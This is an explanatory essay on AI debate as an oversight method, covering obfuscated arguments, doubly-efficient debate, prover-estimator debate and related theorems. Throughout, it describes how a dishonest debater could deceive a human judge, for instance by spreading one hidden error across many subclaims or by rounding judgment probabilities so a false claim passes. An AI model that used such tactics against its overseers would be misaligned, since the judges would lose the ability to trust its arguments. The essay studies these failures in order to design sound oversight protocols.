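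A debater can support a false answer with a subclaim that has about an even chance of being true. Suppose both debaters know that a statement F is false. Let A be the statement that the 10³⁰th binary digit of π is 1. Neither debater can check A, because the digit is too far along to compute. Alice claims that A is true and that A implies F. If the digit is 1, the implication is false because A is true and F is not. If the digit is 0, A is false, but the implication counts as true in logic because its premise is false. Exactly one of her two claims is therefore false, but Bob can't say which without knowing the digit.

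Alice can split each claim again in a similar way, using a new digit each time. After 20 rounds the debate could have reached any of about a million claims, only one of which is false. A judge would question the relevance of π, so in practice Alice would choose uncertain subclaims about physics.

Barnes and colleagues show that debates about counting are vulnerable too when debaters can count exactly over short ranges but only estimate over long ones. If Alice overstates a total by 64, she can add 32 to her estimate for each half, then 16 to each quarter, and so on. After 20 halvings, only about 64 of roughly a million short ranges have a wrong count. If Bob has to guess which half to pursue at each stage, he reaches one of them with probability about 0.00006.

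The team had given up statistical comparisons so that it could find and fix failures faster. Its experiments are therefore good evidence that obfuscated arguments exist, but they do not show how often debaters would use them successfully. In a reply to a comment on *Debate update*, the team said it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

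Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about the physics problems, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. In the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim, one gave it a probability of nearly 100% and the other 96%. If 30 independent claims each had a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 29%. A dishonest Bob can therefore cast serious doubt on a sound argument without identifying an error, and the judge may need to be 99% sure of a single claim to rule against him.

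The judge sees almost the same thing whether Alice is honest or not. Alice presents a complicated argument, and Bob says that it probably contains a mistake but can't say where. Changing who gets the benefit of the doubt only changes which debater the equal caps hurt. If the judge accepts every argument in which Bob can't locate a flaw, the caps hurt Bob, and false claims get through. If the judge rejects arguments because of unspecific doubts, Alice loses when she has a long argument for a true claim.

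Random checks would rarely find a single flaw in a long argument. Sampling works better for arguments that remain correct unless many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are either this robust or short enough to search.

They also doubt that either debater could recognise an obfuscated argument by its structure. An honest debater who reached a conclusion by intuition has to construct a separate argument for the judge, and that argument may differ from the debater's own reasoning as much as a dishonest argument would.

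### Computations that both debaters can run

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the dispute to computations that both debaters can carry out in full. A computation here is a list of instructions that may include human judgments, such as deciding whether a scientific study has a clear flaw. The debaters predict these judgments from what they learned in training, and only the judge asks real people.

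Suppose the computation starts with 1 and doubles it eight times. The result is 256, but Alice claims that it is 250. She has to state the value after four doublings, and says 16. Bob has done the doublings himself and knows that 16 is right, so he disputes the second half. Alice says that the value after six doublings is 64, which is also right, so Bob disputes the last two doublings. She then says that the value after seven is 125, which is wrong, so Bob disputes the step from 64 to 125. The judge doubles 64, gets 128, and rules against Alice.

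Bob only has to compare each of Alice's midpoints with his own. If they differ, he disputes the part before the midpoint, and otherwise he disputes the part after it. The disputed part always starts correctly and ends wrongly. Correct steps can't lead from a correct start to a wrong result, so a dishonest Alice can't avoid an error in that part, even with unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this method settles any computation of T steps using S units of memory, provided human judgments are deterministic. The honest debaters need time of order T log T, and the judge needs time of order S log T. The protocol needs at most one human judgment. For a million steps, the debaters go through about 20 midpoints, and the judge then checks a single step.

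An honest Alice runs the computation once to find the midpoints, and an honest Bob runs it to check them. Their running times differ by at most a constant factor, so a cap that is high enough for one is about high enough for the other.

The primality debate used the same kind of halving, but the disputed computation divided N by every number up to √N, which takes about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. Alice could give its state at each midpoint without running it, by saying that no factor had been found so far, and Bob could not check her claims. Equal debaters avoid this problem when both can run the whole computation.

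If the computation uses a lot of memory, the judge may still take too long to read the midpoints. In a second protocol, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier ones it depends on. The judge's time is then of order l log T, where l is the length of a question put to a person. The debaters' time and the number of human judgments stay the same.

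### Renting computation from untrusted servers

The same approach works for a client who rents computing power from servers that may be faulty or dishonest. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum have several servers run the same program. If their answers differ, the client can find the right one using a protocol with logarithmically many rounds, as long as at least one server is honest. They built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and found it practical on real cloud servers.

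Sending the full contents of memory at each midpoint would be slow, so the servers send a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the data. If they compute the fingerprint from small blocks, a server can later prove what one block contained without sending the rest. This reduces the client's work, but a server that could find two different memories with the same fingerprint could swap one for the other. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on the dishonest servers' computing power, while doubly-efficient debate does not require one.

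Canetti and colleagues also have a one-round protocol that does not rely on such a cap. It covers a narrower set of computations and uses algebraic methods, which fail when the computation queries a black box such as human judgment.

Neither approach relies on a majority. The client assumes one server is honest and able to run the program, while developers who use debate hope that rewarding the winner will give at least one debater a reason to expose the other's lies. If all the servers gave the same wrong answer, the client would have no dispute to settle. Debate would fail in the same way if Bob chose not to object.

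### Judgments that people would disagree about

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model human judgment as random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. Alice states this probability at every step. Suppose she says a person would find a flaw with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and rules for Alice if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

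If Bob doesn't object, the debaters draw an answer with the stated probability and continue. To keep the draw fair, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, which is evenly distributed as long as at least one debater picked their number at random.

A dishonest Alice can now spread a lie over many steps. Suppose a computation asks 1,000 independent questions and returns "yes" only if every answer is "yes". If each answer has a 0.999 probability of being "yes", the computation returns "yes" with probability 0.37. If Alice rounds every probability up to 1, the computation always returns "yes". Even if Bob objects to one of her figures, a judge who asks a hundred people that question will probably hear a hundred "yes" answers.

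The theorem for random judgments therefore limits how sensitive the computation can be. It requires that shifting every judgment's probability by at most ε shifts the probability of the final answer by at most Kε. The honest debaters then need time of order K²T log T, while the judge needs time of order K² + l log T and about K² human judgments. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and at most 2/5 if it is false, and repeating the debate widens this gap. In the example with 1,000 questions, K is at least 632, so K² is at least about 400,000 and the debate saves the judge no work. In general, debate saves work only if K is much smaller than √T.

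When K is fixed, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would ask for about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. A sharper analysis might reduce that number.

Alice and Bob again do nearly equal work, since each uses the same number of samples to estimate the human answer at every step. This assumes they can predict people's judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this may overestimate AI systems' ability, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

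### Gains that complexity classes do not show

Doubly-efficient debate seems to add nothing in terms of complexity classes. If both honest debaters and the judge run in polynomial time, a single polynomial-time program can simulate all three and output the verdict. With deterministic judgment, the debate can therefore settle only problems in P, given access to the same human judgments. A judge with enough time could solve these problems without debaters.

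The benefit is that the judge does much less work. Suppose a computation contains a million human judgments that take a minute each. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to make them all, but with the protocol for deterministic judgment, that person makes only one.

Alice may also propose a solution, such as a research plan, and then argue that it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their theorems to this case by giving an honest Alice the solution in advance. The debates then settle problems in NP, or in MA, the version of NP in which a randomised procedure checks the solution. Barnes and Christiano reach the same limit and conclude that with polynomial-time debaters "we can only trust conclusions in MA".

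Here, as in the small-circuit example, equal caps can hurt Alice more than Bob. Alice has to find the solution and then defend it, but the theorem accounts only for the time she needs to defend it. Bob just has to check what she shows him.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the debaters can produce an argument whose every step a person could check, even though the judge will check very few. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the original paper, explains why this may take too much computation. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem quickly, while a solution that people could follow would be far longer.

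The post argues that any AI reasoning can be broken down into steps that people can judge. It relies on the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that a standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so translating one into the other should lengthen it only polynomially. But the result can still be far too long to check. If an AI system takes 10,000 steps and each one requires 10,000 steps that a person could check, the full argument has 100 million steps.

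Expanding only the part in dispute saves work if Bob knows which step to dispute. Alice writes out her own 10,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands it into 10,000 checkable steps, for a total of 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. However, some of Alice's steps may be answers to questions that neither debater can answer quickly. She can make up those answers so that exactly one is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob then has to expand all 10,000 steps to be sure of finding the wrong one, which brings the total back to 100 million.

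The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the primality debate, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. If she claims none does, he names the factor and wins. She could instead admit she doesn't know. The judge would then need a reason to think the two questions were equally hard before holding this against her in the original debate.

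This test requires Bob to create questions that he can answer and that Alice cannot distinguish from the real ones. He can't do this for some problems, such as finding an input for which a cryptographic hash function gives one fixed output, because he would have to solve the puzzle himself to know an answer. But if the required output varies from puzzle to puzzle, he can choose the input first and calculate the output from it. The post leaves open which problems this kind of debate could settle. Prover-estimator debate, a different approach to obfuscated arguments, may require more computation from Bob than from Alice.

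## Giving the second debater more computation than the first

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument in ordinary recursive debate because he has to say which of Alice's subclaims is false. In prover-estimator debate, he instead estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If neither debater can locate the flaw in her argument, she can't do this, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs only a limited amount of computation to make these estimates, but he needs much more than Alice does.

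### One round

Suppose the question is whether a code change works. Alice answers "yes", and Bob puts the probability of "yes" at 80%. Alice says whether his figure is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, for example that the change passes each of q tests. The debaters agreed beforehand on a rule for combining the subclaims, such as a majority vote.

Bob replies with a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, so three subclaims require eight probabilities. These also determine the probability that each subclaim is true.

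The protocol then checks whether Bob's new figures agree with his old one. It draws a combination at random according to his new probabilities and applies the agreed rule to it. Suppose Bob originally said 80%, but the claim would hold in 95% of such draws. If Alice called 80% too low, she earns, on average, 0.15 times the stake for that round. If she called it too high, she loses the same amount on average, and if she called it about right, she earns nothing. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

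Alice then picks one of the subclaims, and the next round is about Bob's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draw. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the judge's evidence, so Alice can't tailor it to how the debate reached that point.

At the start, the protocol also draws "yes" or "no" according to Bob's first probability and gives Alice a small reward if the draw matches her answer. When Bob's probabilities are all correct, this is the only reward she can expect, and she gets it only by answering correctly.

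### Why the stakes grow

A dishonest Bob could try to hide a large error about the claim by making small errors about many subclaims. How well this works depends on the argument's *stability*, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε.

For example, suppose a claim holds if at least two of three subclaims are true, and in fact all three are. For each of the three possible pairs of subclaims, Bob assigns a 1% chance that only that pair is false. He assigns the remaining 97% to all three subclaims being true. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so his probability for each is off by 2 percentage points. His probability for the conclusion is off by 3 points, because any false pair overturns it. No other choice of probabilities gives a higher ratio between these errors, so ρ is 1.5.

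The July 2026 version corrects an error in the 2025 preprint's definition of stability. The preprint considered only errors in *conditional* probabilities, meaning Bob's estimate for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. In the example, he says that if the first subclaim is false, there is an even chance that the second is false too. That conditional estimate is wrong by 50%, so the old definition did not count his errors as small. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim separately, so it covers errors that Bob has arranged to occur together. It makes ρ equal to fractional block sensitivity, a measure from query complexity theory.

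The protocol multiplies the stake by ρ each round so that a debater never gains by hiding an error. Suppose the claim is true, ρ is 4, and the debaters split claims twice before the judge answers. The initial reward is 1/64, and the later stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob says 80% instead of 100%, Alice loses a fifth of her initial reward, so he gains about 0.003.

If he then gives honest figures for the subclaims, they imply 100%, and he loses 0.2 × 1/16, or 0.0125. To stay consistent with 80%, he has to understate some subclaim by at least 0.05, and Alice picks that one. If he is honest in the next round, he loses 0.05 × 1/4, again 0.0125. If he hides the error once more, he has to be wrong by at least 0.0125 about some smaller subclaim. The judge then answers at a stake of 1, so he loses at least 0.0125. In each case, he loses at least four times what he gained.

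### The theorem as a statement about caps

The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, starts from a set 𝒜 of strategies that Alice can use. A way of splitting up a question is *𝒜-provable* if one strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers the question, every subclaim below it, and the requests for evidence at the bottom.

The completeness part of the theorem assumes that the split is 𝒜-provable on at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions and ρ-stable on at least the same fraction. Then 𝒜 contains an honest Alice whose expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. This guarantee holds against a Bob of any size, so giving him more computation doesn't weaken it.

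Soundness requires neither stability nor 𝒜-provability. For every Alice in 𝒜, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where P is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly and η is a margin of error chosen in advance. An Alice who always lies can therefore expect at most η. This Bob is a circuit of size O(q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question, and each gate in the circuit may call a strategy from 𝒜. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

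The theorem limits Alice to the set 𝒜 for both completeness and soundness. Completeness fails if that limit is too low for an honest Alice to answer her own subclaims. Soundness is guaranteed only against a dishonest Alice within 𝒜, whereas doubly-efficient debate allows the dishonest debater unlimited computation.

Alice's cap therefore determines how strong Bob must be. The theorem measures his computation in calls to strategies like hers, so if each of her moves takes a thousand times as long, each of his calls can too. Developers can't give Bob the advantage he needs by training a larger model and using it for both roles.

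Developers could give the two debaters different computation budgets. If Bob, the second debater, needed a million times as much computation as Alice and the developers could give him at most 10¹² operations, Alice would get only 10⁶. Debate would no longer guarantee that she could defend true statements with subclaims that take more than 10⁶ operations to answer, even though the same model could have defended them with a larger budget.

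### What Bob's advantage costs

The number of subclaims per round, q, has the largest effect on the size of Bob's circuit. Raising q from 2 to 5 increases the factor q·2³ᑫ from 128 to 163,840, and at q = 10 it is about 10¹⁰. An earlier version of the proof had 2²ᑫ in place of 2³ᑫ, which gives 5,120 at q = 5.

This is in tension with stability, because robust arguments usually combine many pieces of evidence. A claim that needs both of two true subclaims has ρ = 2, while one that needs most of five true subclaims has a ρ of about 1.67. The second argument is more robust, but its factor is 1,280 times as large. For the vote among 99 published papers described by Li and colleagues, the factor would be about 10⁹¹. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require q to stay constant as questions get longer, so a debate about a large body of evidence has to divide it over many rounds.

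Bob also needs a larger circuit because the margin η must be small compared with Alice's reward for honesty, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Otherwise, she could make up for what she loses by lying with gains within the margin. For their equilibrium result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, where ε is a small fraction such as 0.01. Bob's circuit grows with 1/η², so each additional round multiplies its size by about ρ².

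A complete argument with d steps and q subclaims at every step has qᵈ pieces at the bottom. The bound on Bob's circuit grows more slowly than qᵈ only if ρ² is less than q. When a claim depends on a majority of five subclaims, ρ² is about 2.8, so Bob eventually needs less computation than it would take to write out the whole argument. When a claim needs both of its two subclaims, ρ² is 4, and the bound grows faster than the argument.

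Even in the favourable case, the bound on Bob's circuit falls below the size of the full argument only after many rounds. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.01, a majority of five and the unknown constant set to 1, this takes more than 60 rounds, by which point the argument has over 10⁴⁴ pieces. The theorem gives an upper bound, so a much smaller circuit might do just as well, but the theorem does not show that a modest advantage for Bob is enough in a debate of realistic size.

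Stability also helps during training. If Bob guesses which of five subclaims to attack at each level of ordinary recursive debate, he finds a single flaw ten levels down about once in 10 million debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that with a stable argument, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. For a majority of five over ten rounds, ρᵈ is about 165.

### How Bob wins without finding the flaw

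*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be confident that it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the person who wrote it may not know either.

Suppose Alice divides such a function into five parts and claims that all five are correct. Both debaters know that exactly one part has a bug, but neither knows which. Bob says there is no chance that the whole function is correct. He then assigns a probability of 1/5 to each of the five combinations with exactly one faulty part. This is consistent with his first answer because each of these combinations contains a bug. Each part on its own has an 80% chance of being correct.

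Alice now has to pick a part and say in which direction Bob is wrong. If she says that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 once in five, which averages to zero. Saying that it is too high also averages to zero. If she splits the part into five smaller pieces, Bob gives each a 96% chance of being correct, and she still has no guess that gains her anything on average. She also earns no initial reward, since she answered "yes" and Bob's probability of "yes" was zero.

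Bob's probabilities are *indistinguishable* from the truth in this example. This means that for every test Alice could run with little computation, making only a few calls to her own strategy, the average result on the true answers differs by less than a small amount δ from the average result on answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. Her choice of subclaim, her choice of direction and the calculation of her reward are all tests of this kind, so she can't gain much from them on average.

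The proof builds Bob's probabilities by repeated correction, starting with the same probability for every combination of answers. If Alice has a test that can tell these probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates and looks for another test. Bob's probabilities are finished when no such test remains. A standard result on this kind of step-by-step optimisation limits the number of corrections to 9·2ᑫ/δ². With δ = 0.1, the limit is 3,600 for two subclaims and 28,800 for five.

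Bob's circuit has a limited size because it only has to repeat the corrections. Each correction updates the probabilities of all 2ᑫ combinations, which gives a factor of 2²ᑫ. The proof includes another factor of 2ᑫ for writing out the whole list of probabilities. That factor seems avoidable, since the construction already calculates the whole list at once. The factor d² arises because Alice can gain a little in every round, so δ has to be smaller in longer debates.

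However, nobody can run the procedure that builds this circuit, because it chooses each correction by comparing Bob's figures with the true answers, and finding those can take exponential time. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give developers a way to obtain him. They would have to hope that training produces him, or another Bob who does as well.

The method also assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. If she had planted the bug, she would know which 80% figure was too high and could earn a reward by pointing to it. Bob can prevent this only by calling her strategy and learning what she knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the setting assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, as when one model plays both roles. If Bob can also see Alice's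 reasoning or context, Irving expects that she shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob, but he doesn't expect this to hold if she is a stronger or very different model.

### Which statements each cap loses

If Alice is too weak to answer her own subclaims, true statements are no longer guaranteed to be accepted, but no additional false statements are accepted. The same happens if she knows that a statement is true but has only a fragile argument for it. Bob can then cast doubt on the conclusion by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. Each estimate is too close to the truth for Alice to gain much by attacking it.

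For instance, a long proof with q steps has ρ = q if every step has to be correct. An honest Alice could know the whole proof and still lose if the protocol sets its stakes for a lower ρ. Setting the stakes for ρ = q would protect her, but the bound on Bob's circuit would then grow faster than the number of steps in the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating such claims separately, for example by requiring machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate only for claims based on noisy evidence.

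An argument can also be stable without being 𝒜-provable. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving pointed out that the algebraic method used in interactive proofs can turn any problem into a large number of redundant claims. This would make the argument stable, but Alice might be unable to work out whether the new claims were true, so requiring 𝒜-provability rules out this trick.

If Bob has less computation than the theorem gives him, completeness still holds, because the guarantee for an honest Alice applies to every Bob, however weak. But the theorem no longer guarantees that he can stop her from profiting when she lies. She may still be unable to profit, because the theorem shows only that a certain amount of computation is enough for Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the minimum he needs.

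When a complicated argument could be either honest or obfuscated, prover-estimator debate gives Bob the benefit of the doubt. It therefore protects against false claims by giving up some true ones. Beth Barnes, who had worked on the physics debates between people, objected mainly to this. In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of debate. The problem had been to tell obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look similar, and Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the original examples.

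Barnes saw two remaining sources of hope. The first is that most things debaters know might have an honest argument that is both compact and stable. In the physics experiments, honest debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is that a protocol might detect whether the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would quickly find any flaw in it. This could let an honest Alice win with a long and fragile argument.

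Jacob Pfau, replying to Barnes, thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem but had not already realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. But he also said the small circuits for Bob in the proof might be too weak a result to matter in practice. The numbers above give some support to that worry.

### A Bob for each Alice, and only on average

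The guarantee for false statements is weaker than the one for true statements, partly because each dishonest Alice may need a different Bob. The proof makes Bob's probabilities accurate only on the subclaims that a particular Alice tends to produce, and they might be badly wrong on the subclaims of an Alice who argues differently.

Game theorists describe this situation with a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to the strategy that does best once a follower has chosen the best reply to it. In prover-estimator debate, Alice leads and Bob follows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend imitating this in training by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her. The theorem does not guarantee that such training will succeed, and Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that their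 trained agents fell into degenerate strategies.

Second, the guarantee applies to averages over many questions. Suppose 1% of code changes of a certain kind contain a bug, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each change a 99% chance of working, and Alice always says that it works. She expects the same reward for a faulty change as for a good one. Bob's 99% is right for the changes as a group, but the reward for any one change is only weak evidence of whether that change works.

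Occasional lies can also have little effect on the average. If Alice lies on 1% of the questions, her reward from correct answers falls by 1%. If the margin η is also 1% of the full reward, the theorem does not guarantee that lying leaves her worse off. A smaller margin would give that guarantee, but dividing η by ten multiplies the bound on Bob's circuit by a hundred.

Theorem 6.2 uses this to limit how often Alice is wrong. Suppose 𝒜-provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε of the questions, η is at most ε times the full reward, and neither debater could gain as much as ε times the full reward by playing better. Then in every equilibrium with Alice as the leader, she answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions incorrectly, which is less than 5% when ε = 0.01. The 5ε is the sum of 2ε for the questions that fail a condition, ε for Bob's margin and 2ε for imperfect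 play.

Because of these two weaknesses, prover-estimator debate does not settle false statements in the sense defined earlier. But it does give Alice a reason to learn to answer correctly, as long as she trains against a Bob strong enough that she gains nothing by lying.

### Questions that UK AISI leaves open

In its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether anyone can remove one of the factors from Bob's circuit size or prove that it is necessary. It treats this as many separate problems, because the number of rounds, the number of subclaims, the stability and the margin of error enter the bound for different reasons. For the number of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention an existing algorithm that uses computation linear in the number of combinations, while theirs uses a quadratic amount, but the existing algorithm adds a factor about as large as the number of weights in the debaters'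 neural networks.

UK AISI also asks for protocols that reach honest or correct answers in equilibrium when both players have less computation than the theorem allows. This is harder than removing a factor from Bob's circuit, because lowering Alice's cap reduces the number of subclaims she can answer. One approach, suggested in the agenda, is to require only honesty, defined so that a debate returns the model's genuine best guess when it can't work out the right answer. The hope is that this would need less stability and computation.

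UK AISI thinks the procedure for building Bob probably has to take exponential time, but asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version would work. Such a version would give developers a practical way to construct Bob, which the current theorem does not.

The agenda still uses the older, two-parameter definition of stability and leaves open whether a better one exists. It attributes an exponential factor of 2ᑫ to how that definition handles subclaims one after another. The corrected proof replaces the definition, but the exponential factor remains because Bob still needs a probability for every combination of answers.

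Most real arguments also have at least one fragile step. For example, Alice may have to interpret the question before presenting any evidence, and a mistake there can ruin the rest of her argument. UK AISI notes that the theorems assume everyone, including Bob, knows such steps, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suspects that accidental mistakes do less damage than deliberate ones and asks for a proof that a protocol could prevent deliberate mistakes under a weaker stability condition.

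## How weak the second debater can be when arguments are robust

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the known bound on the computation this takes is enormous. Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the same class of robust arguments in which Bob doesn't make these estimates. Instead, he works out how easily errors in Alice's answers could overturn her conclusion. If a small enough number of errors could overturn it, he objects and wins. Otherwise, he picks one of her subclaims at random, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

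### Objecting or drawing lots

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. Alice answers the question, splits it into q subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't give her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses at once. Bob then calculates a number, ρ, that measures how fragile her argument is. If ρ is above a limit the developers chose in advance, Alice loses. If not, Bob draws a subclaim, and Alice has to defend her answer by splitting that subclaim in the same way. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

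Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Without reading any of the papers, Bob can choose one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking one she is wrong about.

If the second debater drew from all 99 papers, his guaranteed chance would fall to about one in six. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported her, that chance would be at most one in 50, so the rules let him object.

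### Measuring fragility

The number ρ is the *fractional block sensitivity* of Alice's argument. A set of her answers is a *sensitive block* if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. If a claim is true when at least two of its three subclaims are true, and Alice says all three are true, the sensitive blocks are the three pairs of answers and the full set.

Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, so that for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

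ρ = max Σ w(B)

In the example, each pair can have a weight of 1/2. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so the weights of its pairs add up to exactly its limit. The total weight of all the pairs is 1.5.

*On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) derives the measure from block sensitivity, an older measure that allows only weights of 0 or 1. Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that can be chosen without overlap. Any two pairs chosen from three subclaims overlap, so here it equals 1.

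A problem of this form, with a sum to maximise and limits on other sums, is a *linear program*. Each one has a *dual*, a matching minimisation problem with the same optimal value. As *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) notes, the dual here defines a quantity called fractional certificate complexity. It puts a weight t(i) on each subclaim i, requires the weights within every sensitive block to add up to at least 1, and looks for the smallest total:

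ρ = min Σ t(i)

A weight of 1/2 on each of the three subclaims gives every pair a weight of 1, and the total is again 1.5. Because the two totals agree, neither can be improved.

Bob's lottery comes directly from the dual. He draws subclaim i with probability t(i)/ρ, which in the example is 1/3 for each.

The two programs describe a game of hide-and-seek in which Alice hides her errors in a sensitive block and Bob checks one subclaim. If Alice chooses the block at random, in proportion to the weights w(B), each subclaim is false with probability at most 1/ρ, so Bob finds an error with at most that probability whichever subclaim he checks. He can guarantee a probability of 1/ρ by choosing his subclaim at random in proportion to the weights t(i), because his choice then falls in any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. For a majority of three, 1/ρ is 2/3.

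The best lottery may draw some subclaims more often than others. Suppose a claim needs A to be true and also at least one of B and C, and Alice says that all three are true. Her conclusion is false if she is wrong about A, or about both B and C. In the dual, A can have a weight of 1 and B and C 1/2 each, so Bob draws A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. If Alice's conclusion is false, he draws a subclaim she is wrong about with probability at least 1/2. If she were wrong only about A, an even lottery would find the error only a third of the time.

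Bob does need to solve the program. The program has one constraint for every sensitive block, so with three subclaims there are at most seven constraints, but with 99 there could be about 2⁹⁹. If the rule is a majority vote, only the number of answers in a block matters, so Bob can find the solution with one line of arithmetic. For a complicated rule with many subclaims, the program could be too hard for a weak Bob to solve. Li and colleagues assume that the agreed rule is simple.

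### Catching a lie

If Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, she loses with probability at least

ρ⁻ᵈ

where ρ is now the limit that the developers set and d is the number of rounds. The proof follows a single error down through the debate.

If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, she must have answered at least one subclaim wrongly, because correct answers to all of them would have given the correct conclusion. Reversing all her wrong answers would therefore change her conclusion, so those subclaims form a sensitive block. The dual gives that block a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore draws one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case Alice has to defend a wrong answer in the next round too. If this happens in all d rounds, she reaches the judge with a wrong answer and loses.

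Suppose every claim has three subclaims and the debate has four levels, so there are 81 subclaims at the bottom. If a single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer, the limit ρ determines how many debates developers need to reduce the chance of missing a lie to 1%.

| Rule and Alice's answers at each level | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
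| Majority; she says all three are true | 1.5 | 16/81, or 0.198 | 21 |
| Majority; she says two are true and one is false | 2 | 1/16, or 0.063 | 72 |
| All must hold; she says all three are true | 3 | 1/81, or 0.012 | 371 |
| All must hold; she says one is false | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a claim rests on a majority of three supposedly true subclaims, it can be false only if at least two of them are false. This applies at every level, so a false conclusion needs at least 16 false subclaims among the 81 at the bottom. If a claim instead requires all three subclaims to hold, one false subclaim at the bottom is enough to make the conclusion false.

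In the last row, Alice argues for "no" by saying that a claim fails because one of its parts fails. Bob has only that part to examine, so he can't miss a lie. This makes her argument as robust as possible, even though the same rule makes an argument for "yes" the most fragile.

When arguments are robust, debate saves more work as the number of levels grows. With ten levels there are 59,049 subclaims at the bottom, but 264 debates are enough when ρ is 1.5. Debate saves no work when arguments are fragile. In the four-level case where all subclaims must hold, the 371 debates would take more human judgments than checking all 81 subclaims individually.

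The guarantee holds for each question separately, even if Alice has unlimited computation. Because Bob uses the same procedure against every Alice, enough repetition settles false statements in the strict sense defined earlier.

This depends, though, on the agreed rule being valid. A modelling assumption can be wrong even when most papers in a field support it. If the rule lets Alice infer from those papers that the assumption is true, she can win with only true answers, and Bob has no error to draw. Li and colleagues require that people can easily check whether the rule is valid for a given way of splitting a claim, and they allow the rule to exclude cases that are hard to check. When the doubtful step in a dispute is the inference from the evidence, that check may be the hardest part, and the theorem doesn't make it easier.

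### Doing without Bob

Bob's procedure doesn't require an opponent. The judge's computer could solve the same linear program and run the same lottery, so the procedure would need only Alice and a judge who asks her for details at random. This is consistent with the oracle result for interactive proofs, where the example was a claim that would be false if even one of 2²⁰⁰ responses were an exception.

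*How to Avoid Debate* reaches a similar conclusion without a second debater. It calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgments it uses are wrong. In one of its protocols, the prover first commits cryptographically to all the questions and answers, so she can't change them later. The judge then opens about 2/ε of them at random and checks each against the real source of judgments. With ε = 0.1, the judge makes 20 checks. If more than a tenth of the answers are wrong, the chance that the judge opens none of the wrong ones is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computation.

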